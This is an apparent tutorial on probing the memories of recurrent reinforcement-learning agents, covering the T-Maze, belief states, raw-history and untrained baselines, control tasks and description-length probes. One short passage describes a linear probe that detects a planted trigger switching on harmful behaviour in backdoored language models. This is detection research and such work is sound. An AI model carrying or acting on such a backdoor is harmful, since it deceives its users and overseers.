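# Testing whether a recurrent agent encodes hidden variables: probe capacity, raw-history baselines and untrained networks

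## What a probe of an agent's memory measures, and three ways to score high

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity out of a neural network's internal activity. The method spread through research on language, where people tested whether the activity in one layer of a network revealed a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length. Researchers also use probes on reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Many of these agents contain a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from each time step to the next and updates it with every new observation. Researchers train a probe to recover from that vector something the agent cannot see, such as the layout of a building. When the probe scores well, they usually conclude that the agent represents that thing. They may be right, but a probe can also score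 well in two other ways, and much of the work in a careful probing study goes into telling the three apart.

### An agent in a corridor

A simple task called the T-Maze shows the problem. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent agents on it in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. The agent starts at one end of a corridor that leads to a crossroads. A treasure worth 4 points lies either up or down from the crossroads, and a cue that indicates which is visible only at the start. The agent loses 0.1 points each time it bumps into a wall. To do well, it has to walk the whole corridor, which is 50 or 100 steps long in these experiments, and still remember the cue when it arrives.

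*Partial observability* means that the agent's current observation does not determine the state of its environment. In the T-Maze, the state consists of the agent's position and the layout (treasure up or treasure down). A cell halfway along the corridor looks the same under either layout, so the layout is a *hidden variable*, a feature of the environment that the agent does not observe directly. The agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far, and its first entry contains the layout information the agent needs at the crossroads.

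The history grows with every step. A recurrent network compresses it into a vector of fixed length, the *memory* m, by applying one learned function over and over:

m_t = u(m_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here a_{t−1} is the last action and o_t is the new observation. The memory of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common type of recurrent network, consists of two vectors, so a probe that receives only one of them misses part of what the network carries forward.

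The *belief* is the probability distribution over the hidden variable given the history, as Bayes' rule gives it. For the full state s, one line updates the belief b after an action a and a new observation o′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) · Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

T is the probability that the action takes the environment from s to s′, O is the probability of the observation in s′, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The sum updates the old probabilities to account for the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the new observation was likely. Summing b over all positions gives the belief about the layout.

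In the T-Maze, the layout is easy to track. Before the cue, the belief puts ½ on each layout. A cue for "up" has probability 1 under one layout and 0 under the other, so the belief becomes certain once the agent sees it, and stays certain because the layout never changes. Position can be harder to track. Lambrechts and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3 at each step. Suppose the agent is certain that it is in the tenth cell, chooses to go right, and a random move is equally likely to go in any of four directions. After one update, the belief puts 0.775 on the eleventh cell (0.7 + 0.3/4), 0.15 on the tenth, where the agent stays if it bumps into either side wall, and 0.075 on the ninth. All three cells look alike, so the new observation doesn't change these probabilities, and the next step spreads them further.

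There is good theoretical reason to look for beliefs in an agent's memory, because an agent that knows its belief can act optimally without the rest of its history. Lambrechts, in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces this result to Karl Åström's 1965 work. The belief update also has the same form as the memory update, since both compute a new summary from the old one, an action and an observation. But other summaries suffice too. The complete history is one, and in the T-Maze without random moves, a single bit for the cue is another, provided the agent recognises the crossroads when it gets there. Good play alone therefore does not show that an agent holds a belief over the whole state.

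Papers on this subject use the same terms for different things. In Lambrechts and colleagues, "hidden state" means the network's internal vector. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023), which trains recurrent networks to predict reward in tasks modelled on experiments with mice, uses the phrase for states of the task, which the network cannot see. "Belief" also varies in meaning. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (2019) uses "belief-state" for the agent's memory vector itself, so decoding a map from it does not involve calculating a posterior distribution. It is safest to avoid "hidden state" altogether and use *hidden variable* for the feature of the environment, *memory* for the vector in the network, and *belief* for the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

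### How researchers train a probe

The simplest probe is linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write it in a form that for an agent's memory becomes

ŷ = g(W m + c)

where ŷ is the prediction and W and c are the probe's own parameters. If the target is a number, g does nothing. If the target is a category, g turns the raw scores into probabilities. A more expressive probe puts one or more nonlinear layers between the memory and the prediction.

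To probe a T-Maze agent for the layout, the researcher first freezes the agent's weights so that training the probe doesn't change them. The agent then runs through many episodes, and at every step the researcher records its memory vector and the true layout, which the simulator provides even when the agent no longer sees it. The researcher trains the probe on some of the episodes, adjusting W and c to reduce its prediction error, and scores it on the rest. All steps from an episode must go into the same set, either training or test. The layout is the same at every step of an episode and neighbouring memory vectors tend to be similar, so a random split of single steps would put near-copies of the test items into the training data.

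Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure on a larger scale in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained agents to reach given coordinates in simulated houses. The agents had no vision and no collision sensor, only a reading of their own position and heading. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier to tell from the agent's memory whether its last action had ended in a collision. The classifier was right 98% of the time on held-out data, where random guessing would reach 50%. A classifier that used only ten of the memory's 3,072 components still reached 96%. Wijmans and colleagues took the 98% as a strong sign that the agent had learned a collision sensor.

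### Three explanations of one score

Suppose a probe correctly predicts the T-Maze layout in nearly every held-out record. One possible reason is *learned computation*, meaning that training led the network to extract this variable from its history and keep it up to date because reward depended on it.

Lambrechts and colleagues found evidence for this. They measured the mutual information between memory and belief, which is how much one tells you about the other, in bits, and it rose along with reward during training. In the corridor of length 50 it reached about 6.5 bits, close to the limit of 6.67 for 102 possible states, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. A policy needs only one bit. The agents probably encoded far more because they learned to estimate future reward, and with discounting the value of the treasure depends on how far away it is. When the researchers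 added random variables unrelated to reward, information about the relevant variables rose during training and information about the irrelevant ones fell, which would be unlikely if the network simply stored all its input.

A probe may also score high because of *retention*. A recurrent network, trained or not, mixes each observation into its memory, and traces of past observations stay there for a while. If the variable is easy to read from those traces, a probe will score well on a memory that only stores observations. The T-Maze layout is about as easy to read as a variable can be, because a single past observation reveals it. Measuring mutual information does not rule out retention. The belief is a function of the history, so a memory that kept the entire history would share as much information with the belief as possible without having computed it.

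*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) gives an example from outside the study of agents. Classifiers recovered a number's remainder on division by 16 with perfect accuracy from a trained network, from the raw digits, and from a network with random weights. This is expected for numbers in base 8, because the remainder depends only on the last two digits, so a classifier can recover it from any representation that keeps the digits in place.

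Random weights can preserve the input and also make hidden variables linearly decodable. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two simulated quantities through a fixed random transformation and then through a small untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost exactly, as well as it did from a trained network. With enough random nonlinear combinations of the input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth target. It is less clear how far this carries over to a recurrent network that has to hold a cue for 50 steps, since traces can fade and the network may need training to retain them. Even after training, the LSTM agents in the T-Maze of length 50 struggled to reach a high return, and their memory shared much less information with the belief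 than that of the other recurrent designs.

The remaining possibility is *probe inference*, in which the probe works out the variable itself. For example, if the agent's memory were a plain list of its past moves, a probe with several layers could learn to compute the agent's position by subtracting the number of steps left from the number of steps right. Barez and colleagues distinguish between properties that can be computed from a representation and properties that the representation encodes. They add that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

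Something like this happened, in part, when Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to predict from a blind agent's memory which areas of a house were open floor. When the agent had walked along one wall, this decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor, although the agent had never touched the second wall. The decoder could have learned how houses are built from its own training data, so that knowledge need not have been in the agent's memory. The memory still mattered a good deal. Predicted maps overlapped the true ones by 32.5% on average with the trained agent's memory and by 12.5% with the memory of a network with random weights. Wijmans and colleagues therefore call the memory necessary but not sufficient for predictions about unvisited places. One score can reflect all three causes in different amounts.

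Each comparison in the table changes either the probe's inputs or its labels. A control task keeps the trained memory as input and assigns the labels at random. A raw-history baseline replaces the memory with past observations and actions, and an untrained baseline uses the memory of a network with random weights.

| Explanation of the high score | Where the work happened | Control that speaks to it |
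|---|---|---|
| Learned computation | In the agent, through training | Untrained baseline |
| Retention | In the environment, which made the variable easy to read from past observations | Raw-history baseline, untrained baseline |
| Probe inference | In the probe | Control task, raw-history baseline |

No single control shows that the agent learned to compute the hidden variable. This becomes more plausible as the probe's score on the trained memory exceeds the scores in all of these comparisons by a wider margin, but the trained network may still score higher only because it retains more information.

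### The claims that rest on the difference

Some of the strongest claims about what agents know rest partly on decoders. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that their agents build maps, though they also have behavioural evidence, because a second agent that started with the first one's memory took shorter routes. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that the recurrent network "implements a filter", a running calculation that yields information about the belief. Their mutual-information estimates come from a neural network trained to produce them, which can do inference itself, as a flexible probe can. Kutluozen and colleagues observe that researchers often use linear probing to test for a "world model", an internal model of how the environment works.

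*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) used linear decoders to recover a foraging agent's position relative to its starting point from its recurrent memory, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The paper treats this as a sign of memory and planning. The evidence for planning is weaker, because an agent that tends to keep moving in one direction has a predictable future position whether or not it plans, and a probe given its last few positions might predict the future nearly as well. Decoding improved over training, which is evidence against the explanation that an arbitrary network would retain the same information. But training also changes how an agent moves, and the comparison had to leave out part of each run because agents died sooner early in training.

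The explanations also predict different behaviour when the T-Maze agent sees two unreliable cues that disagree. An agent whose memory keeps an up-to-date belief should weigh the cues by their reliability, while one whose memory retains only the first observation will follow that observation. A probe trained on ordinary episodes could score equally well on both agents. A high score also doesn't show whether the agent acts on the variable at all, and testing that requires intervening on the memory.

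A probe used as an alarm only has to go off at the right moments, so it hardly matters whether the model computed the signal or merely passed it through. Barez and colleagues describe such a probe, a linear detector for language models with a planted trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation.

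## Fixing the claim, the target variable, the data and the score

A study that draws conclusions about what an agent knows needs more evidence than an alarm does, and how much more depends on its exact claim. Researchers make at least four different claims about a hidden variable and an agent's memory:

1. The variable is *recoverable* from the memory. Some function of the memory predicts it, however complicated that function is.
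2. The variable is recoverable *by a simple readout*. A function from a small class that the researcher chose in advance, usually the linear functions, predicts it.
3. The variable is recoverable *because of training*. The same kind of readout does clearly worse on the raw history and on the memory of a network with random weights.
4. The agent *uses* the variable. If someone changes what the memory encodes about it, the agent acts differently.

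Claims further down the list are harder to establish, but an agent's use of a variable does not imply that training put it in the agent's memory. An agent whose recurrent weights stayed random could still learn to act on a cue that its memory happens to retain.

The accuracy of a simple readout can be a poor guide to how much information a network holds. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested this on networks with inputs of nine black or white pixels, small enough for the researchers to calculate exactly how much information about the input each one kept. When they compared networks trained on a task with random ones, a linear decoder ranked the two in the correct order in only 67.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best possible decoder did so in 90.1%. So when a linear probe scores higher on a trained memory than on an untrained one, the trained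 memory may be easier to read without containing more.

Decoding a variable accurately is also weak evidence that the agent uses it. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four learned simulators that a planner used in PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Linear probes for the state of the task scored 0.89 or 0.90 out of a possible 1 on all four simulators, but the planner succeeded in 49% of attempts with the worst simulator and 93% with the best.

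Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar gap within single decisions. A language model had to fetch a key and open a door in a small grid described in text. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into it anyway. Editing the activations from which probes could read the state had little effect on the model's actions, while inserting reasoning text from a different decision changed them strongly.

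### When a network has learned a "world model"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the claims about readouts and training a more formal shape. They describe a network as a chain. An observation function α turns the world W into the network's input X, a function f₁ turns X into internal activations Z, and a function f₂ turns Z into the output Y. The activations contain a world model M, a simplified description of the world, if two routes to M agree:

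φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

On the left, φ takes M directly from the world w. On the right, the network observes the world and computes activations, from which the probe g reads M. For the T-Maze, w is everything that has happened in the episode, α(w) is the history, f₁(α(w)) is the memory, and φ returns the layout.

The equation alone is trivial to satisfy, because a researcher could pick any g and define φ to match. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions fixed beforehand. A very complex g would mostly show that the input contained the necessary information and the network preserved it.

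They then exclude two kinds of trivial success. In one, the input already contains the model, so they call a world model *learned* only if no function as simple as g produces M directly from X. Their example is an n-dimensional system that a network observes through a single measurement at each step. Floris Takens proved that a window of 2n + 1 successive measurements generally contains a smoothly distorted copy of the whole system, so a copy found inside the network may already have been in the data.

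The T-Maze layout fails this test because it is a single entry in the history. The agent's position also fails in a corridor without random moves. If the agent never bumps into the end of the corridor, its position is the number of steps right minus the number of steps left, which is a linear function of the past actions.

The other trivial case is when the output contains the model. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* only if no simple function of the output Y gives the model M. At the crossroads, the layout can be read from the T-Maze agent's estimated values for going up and down, so finding the layout in memory there is unsurprising. Finding it in memory halfway along the corridor is more interesting, because the correct values there are the same under both layouts.

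The word "learned" can mislead, because the condition compares the activations with the input but not with an untrained network. A wide enough random network could satisfy it, and Kutluozen and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth targets, the number of random features a linear probe needs grows only linearly with the number of variables. Li and colleagues suggest a comparison with a random function from X to Z, but only when the input and the activations differ too much in size to compare fairly. Showing that a variable is recoverable because of training always requires comparing the activations with both the input and an untrained network.

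Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output, and *causally complete* if it determines all of it. Their example of a causal model is a neuron that tracked the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a network trained to predict the next character. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write negative text, and fixing it at another made it write positive text. A *local* world model holds only in some situations, and they speculate that this is the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. None of their criteria requires the network to predict what its actions will do. Perfect performance isn't enough to satisfy them, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards from a lookup table.

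### Choosing what to decode

A probe's target can be the true value of the hidden variable, the belief about it, or only the quantity that the agent's choice depends on. These can differ. Suppose a T-Maze agent sees three cues instead of one, each correct with probability 0.8. If all three point up, the belief in "up" is 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.985. If two point up and one points down, the belief is 0.8.

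If the agent's memory keeps only the direction that most of the cues favoured, a probe for the true layout will be right 89.6% of the time. An ideal observer who remembers all three cues is right equally often, because it also chooses the majority direction. But no probe can recover the belief from this memory, because the memory is the same whether the cues were unanimous or split.

A probe for the true value usually outputs probabilities. If the probe is well trained, these are the right probabilities given the agent's memory, but they may differ from the agent's belief, which is the probability given the history. In the example, such a probe would output 0.896 after every majority for "up". Okcu and colleagues estimate the agent's belief from probe outputs of this kind. The entropy of their estimate, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, rose from 1.49 to 2.09 after the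 model had reasoned, while the model's actions became more consistent with the estimate. The model may have become less sure where it was, but its prompt showed the whole grid, so it seems more likely that its activations at the end of the reasoning encoded the location less plainly.

A probe can distinguish the true value from the belief only if the task leaves some uncertainty. In the T-Maze without random moves, the belief puts probability 1 on the actual state, so probing for either is the same test. To probe for the belief, the researcher must also calculate it, which requires knowing the environment's probabilities. When the state is continuous, the exact calculation is usually intractable. For a simulated hiker who observes only a noisy altitude reading, Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the belief with a particle filter, which represents it as a set of sampled candidate states.

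An agent's actions may depend on a quantity much smaller than the full belief, and the agent may encode only that quantity. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units could predict reward accurately in a task with 25 states, even though they encoded the belief poorly. A failed probe for the full belief therefore doesn't show that an agent lacks the information it needs.

### Choosing the histories

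The policy that generates the histories affects what a probe can show. An optimal agent in the T-Maze without random moves goes right at every step, so its position always equals the number of steps it has taken. In the corridor of length 50, the memory can share at most 6.67 bits with the belief, of which one concerns the layout and the rest concern the position. A memory that held the cue and a step counter would reach this maximum without tracking position.

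Having the agent sometimes move at random breaks this link between time and position. Lambrechts and colleagues repeated their measurements with random actions mixed in, up to a fully random policy. The information shared between the memory and the belief still rose during training, though it was lower when the actions were more random. Their main result is therefore less likely to depend on how the trained agent acts.

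The simplest way to check whether a probe relies on elapsed time is to train the same probe on the step number alone. Recurrent networks can track elapsed time with little or no training, and Hennig and colleagues found units tuned to it both before and after training. A probe may also predict the treasure's location from the agent's position, because an agent that has located the treasure will tend to move towards it. A probe trained only on position shows how much of the score this explains.

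Splitting the data by episode keeps near-copies out of the test set only if the episodes differ from one another. With an optimal agent and no random moves, the T-Maze produces two distinct histories, one for each layout. A thousand episodes then contain only 102 distinct memory vectors, and every vector in the test set also occurs in the training set. Even a linear probe with an intercept can fit any labels to these 102 vectors if the memory has at least 101 components and no vector is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed).

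Okcu and colleagues faced this problem because their grid has only 142 possible states and the model received no record of earlier steps. They trained their probes on 80% of the states and tested them on the rest. A test state could still have the same location as a training state, for example one in which the agent did not yet have the key. After reasoning, the location probe was right on 13.1% of the held-out data. Of all 3,194 steps, 762 came from held-out states. The location, key and door probes were all correct both before and after reasoning on 2,465 of the 3,194 steps. If the 13.1% is also a share of steps, the probes must have been right on at least 97% of the steps from training states. A random split of the steps would have put the same states in both the training and test sets, and could have produced a score close to that.

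The networks that Hennig and colleagues trained always respond identically to identical inputs, so before fitting any decoder they added random noise to each unit, with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the unit's own. They fitted the decoders on one session of 1,000 trials and scored them on another. Barez and colleagues also recommend checking results across random seeds and data splits. For a claim about what training produces, the number of trained networks matters more than the number of recorded steps. Hennig and colleagues trained twelve networks for each task, and Lambrechts and colleagues averaged over four training runs.

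### Choosing the score, its floor and its ceiling

For a numerical target, the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the target, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average target. Always predicting the average gives a score of 0, and a perfect probe gives 1. The score can fall below 0 on held-out data. In the PushT comparison, a fifth simulator, which the researchers included as a degenerate case, scored −6.14.

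For a categorical target, accuracy counts correct guesses, and the log-likelihood averages the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. The log-likelihood is usually the better choice because it penalises misplaced confidence. The three-cue example shows the difference. The middle column gives the best possible probe on a memory that holds only the majority direction:

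| Score | Constant guess | Memory of the majority only | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the layout | 50% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Log-likelihood of the layout, in bits | −1.00 | −0.48 | −0.41 |
| R² on the belief | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

Accuracy is unaffected even though the memory cannot distinguish strong evidence from weak. R² on the belief is still 0.95, because most of the variance in the belief comes from whether it favours "up" or "down". The log-likelihood does fall short, reaching 87% of the way from the constant guess's score to the ideal observer's.

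For maps, researchers often use *intersection over union*, as Wijmans and colleagues did for their blind agents. It is the number of cells that are open in both the predicted and the true map, divided by the number that are open in at least one of them. A decoder that has learned nothing about the building can still score well above zero. If 30% of a map is open floor, marking every cell as open scores 0.30.

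The ideal observer's belief sets the ceiling on a probe's score, because no probe can predict a hidden variable better on average than the full history allows. An accuracy of 85% would be mediocre for an agent that saw one reliable cue but excellent for one that saw the three noisy cues. The ceiling also depends on the target, which makes raw scores hard to compare between variables. When Lambrechts and colleagues added four irrelevant variables to the T-Maze, the agent's memory shared more bits with the irrelevant variables than with the relevant ones, even after training. The irrelevant variables had more entropy, and so more information to share.

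Above-chance accuracy is the weakest result a probing study can report, because with enough data almost any correlation between the memory and the label will be statistically significant, including one that arises because both vary with elapsed time. The location probe of Okcu and colleagues reached 13.1% accuracy, about five times the 2.6% expected from a blind guess among the grid's 39 open cells, but far below the 100% available to anyone who could read the prompt.

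Li and colleagues are more generous to such results. They discuss a language-model study in which probes did much better than chance but were far from accurate, and they find it reasonable to take this as evidence that the network did more than memorise surface patterns. But they add that a network may combine a partial world model with unrelated rules of thumb, as a model trained on the board game Othello appears to do. Probes can read the board state from that model's activations, but its predictions also depend on brittle heuristics.

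## Limiting the probe: capacity and control tasks

A probe's score above chance depends on the probe as well as on the agent's memory. *Probe capacity* is the range of functions a probe can learn from its training data. It grows with the number of layers, units and inputs in the probe and with the amount of training data. A probe with enough capacity can infer the hidden variable itself, so drawing conclusions about the agent requires limiting the probe, or at least measuring how much it could have done alone.

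### From linear probes to recurrent decoders

The usual starting point is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no variable and a memory of 3,072 components, like that of the blind navigation agents, it has 3,073 parameters. Even a probe this simple can do some inference. Suppose the T-Maze agent with three 80%-reliable cues only lists them in its memory, with +1 for "up" and −1 for "down". Each "up" cue multiplies the odds on the upper layout by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "down" cue divides them by 4, so

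log-odds of "up" = log 4 · (m₁ + m₂ + m₃)

The belief that Bayes' rule gives is a weighted sum of the memory, so a linear probe with all three weights equal to log 4 outputs it exactly, although the agent never combined the cues.

Researchers can restrict a linear probe further by penalising large weights, which is called *weight decay*. A linear probe trained this way to predict numerical targets is called a ridge probe. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) used one on the LSTM memory of an agent that navigates an unmanned aircraft. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) limited the *rank* of the weight matrix in probes for language models, which forces the probe to compress its input into a few numbers before computing its outputs. This has no effect for a yes-or-no variable, because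 the matrix then has only one row and its rank is already 1. Researchers can also shrink the probe's input. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) did this by multiplying a language model's activations by a fixed random matrix, which reduced them to 64 numbers.

The next step up is a small multilayer network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can learn nonlinear combinations of its inputs. Even such a small network, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, has more than three million parameters on the same 3,072 components.

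A recurrent decoder has the most capacity because it reads a sequence of memory vectors and has its own memory, so it can compute the whole belief update itself. Even if the T-Maze agent's memory held only the current observation, a recurrent decoder could store the cue at the first step and report the layout at the crossroads. Its success would show only that the cue had passed through the agent's memory at some point, as every observation does.

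A probe that reads a short window of successive vectors can do some of the computation itself. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested learned simulators of simple physical systems and gave one of their probes three successive internal vectors. This probe can estimate velocity by subtracting one position from the next, even if no single vector encodes velocity. The window is easier to defend in their case because they used it only for a simulator that itself works from a short run of video frames.

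### The case for linear probes, and the case against

A linear probe can compute less than an MLP, so its success is stronger evidence about what the memory encodes. Neural network layers also typically begin by computing weighted sums, so the part of the agent that chooses actions could extract the same information in the same way. Linear probes are easier to train and have fewer settings that a researcher could adjust until the result looks good.

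The main objection is that an agent may encode a variable nonlinearly and still use it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed such a case with a planner for CartPole, where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They passed the five numbers that describe the cart and pole through a fixed, invertible, nonlinear transformation and had the planner work in the transformed coordinates. A linear probe recovered the original numbers poorly, while an MLP recovered them perfectly. The planner's reward depended on how accurate its predictions were and did not follow the linear probe's score. Because they built the planner around the transformation, the experiment shows that an agent could use a nonlinear code, but not how often training produces one.

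It is hard to tell from the scores alone whether an MLP probe has found a nonlinear code or done the inference itself. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than two million simulated poker hands and probed it for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair. The linear probe was right about 80% of the time and the MLP about 98%. The model may encode the rank nonlinearly, or it may only retain the cards, from which the MLP works out the rank. Decoding was strongest in the early layers, before the model had done much processing, which fits the second explanation better. The main text reports no test of what the MLP could learn by itself, so the gap in accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right.

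### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to measure what a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to predict the part of speech of each word in English text, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. They built the control task as follows:

1. Take every *word type*, meaning every distinct word in the vocabulary, and draw one tag for it at random, with the same frequencies as in the real data.
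2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for a past-tense verb, it is a past-tense verb everywhere.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations, with the random tags in place of the real ones.
4. Score it on held-out text and subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*.

Because the random tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and recalling the tag it learned for that word. Its accuracy therefore measures how well it can memorise each word's tag. It can only guess the tags of words that were absent from the training text, so its accuracy can't reach 100% if the test text contains such words.

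The table gives results for a linear probe and MLPs with one and two hidden layers. The default MLPs have 1,000 units per hidden layer. Dropout, a common way to discourage memorisation, randomly switches off a share of the units (here 40%) during training. The last three rows restrict the linear probe to rank 10 and the MLPs' hidden layers to 10 units.

| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
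|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
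| MLP, two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Real accuracy hardly varies, while control accuracy ranges from 64.0% to 94.1%. The default MLPs scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points higher on the control task, so their extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Dropout made the MLPs slightly less selective. Cutting the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points and more than tripled selectivity. Weight decay and smaller training sets also helped at some settings, but Hewitt and Liang found no setting that worked in every case, and they point out that a researcher would not have guessed the useful values. Without tuning, the linear probe was the most selective, but it still scored 71.2% on random tags, so it can also memorise a great deal.

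Selectivity alone doesn't show the MLPs' advantage on a harder task, predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0% accuracy, and the MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. That MLP did even better on the control task (93.0%), so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless concluded that a bilinear function can't extract some of the information about sentence structure, because MLPs remained more accurate after tuning for selectivity.

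The MLP probe often labelled singular names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. The MLP apparently combined two signals, that a word is a name and that it ends in "s". If so, it made incorrect distinctions that the language model did not make.

### Scoring effort as well as accuracy

A researcher who reports a single probe has to defend the choice of that probe. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting a curve instead. The researcher trains many probes of different complexity and keeps those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These form a *Pareto frontier*, which shows the accuracy available at each level of complexity. For a single number, the paper proposes the *hypervolume*, the area that the frontier encloses. This area is defined only if the researcher sets an upper limit on complexity.

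When probing an agent, it helps to plot accuracy against probe capacity for both the hidden variable and the control task. If accuracy on the hidden variable rises sharply between a linear probe and a ten-unit MLP while control accuracy stays the same, the agent's memory probably encodes the variable nonlinearly. If both rise together, the improvement may come from memorisation.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to learn it in one score. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them, because a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message must also include the information he needs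 to reconstruct it. The total number of bits is the *description length*, which is small only if an easily learned probe predicts the labels well.

One version, the *variational code*, charges for the probe's weights directly and tends to prune units that do not earn their cost. The other, the *online code*, sends the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. For n₁ labels in the first block and K possible labels, the total is

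L = n₁ · log₂ K − Σ_{i ≥ 2} log₂ p_{i−1}(labels in block i | activations in block i)

where p_{i−1} is the probe trained on all blocks before block i. Suppose there are 1,024 yes-or-no labels. If the probe needs only 16 examples before it gives each correct label probability 0.99, the message takes 16 bits plus 1,008 × 0.0145, or about 31 bits. If the probe guesses until it has seen 512 examples and then does equally well, the message takes about 519 bits. Both probes end with the same accuracy.

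Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using the default two-layer MLP. On the activations of ELMo's first contextual layer, the probe's accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code took 96 and 515, compared with about 5,100 without a probe. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The real tags still took fewer kilobits to send (163, compared with 267 for the random tags). Description length was more stable than accuracy across ten probe settings, so there was less need to search for a selective probe.

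The online code is easy to add, since it only requires training the same probe on growing portions of the data. With agents, each block should contain whole episodes. The formula also treats labels as independent, so coding the unchanging T-Maze layout at every step would count the same bit about 50 times. Sampling one memory vector per episode avoids this.

### What takes the place of a word type

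Agents have no vocabulary, so the researcher has to choose what to assign the random labels to. Word types work for part-of-speech tagging because a word largely determines its tag, so a probe could plausibly score well by memorising each word's tag. Common words also occur in both the training and the test text, so the probe can reuse the tags it memorised. For an agent, whatever replaces word types should likewise plausibly predict the hidden variable and recur across episodes.

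The candidates for a T-Maze with a corridor of length 50 are:

| One fixed random label for each | How many there are | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 4 (two cues, corridor, crossroads) | The probe looks up the answer from what the agent sees now |
| Location | 51 | The probe looks up the answer from where the agent is |
| Time step | One per step | The probe looks up the answer from elapsed time |
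| Last three actions | Up to 64 | The probe looks up the answer from recent moves |
| Sequence of three noisy cues | 8 | The probe looks up the answer from stored evidence |

Location is a natural choice when the target is a feature of places, such as which room is nearest. It would be a poor choice when the target is the T-Maze layout, because the corridor is the same under both layouts, so a lookup table over locations could not score well.

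The control is useless when there are too few types. If the agent sees one reliable cue that determines the layout, there are only two possible cues and four ways to label them "up" or "down". Two of the four give both cues the same label, and the other two are the real task and the real task with its labels swapped, so the researcher can learn little about the layout from any control task. Three noisy cues make eight possible sequences and 256 ways to label them. If the memory is simply a list of the cues, a linear probe can fit 104 of these labellings perfectly, while an MLP with enough hidden units can fit all 256, so the control separates the two probes. With so few sequences, the result depends on which labels are drawn, so the researcher should repeat the control with several sets of random labels and average the results.

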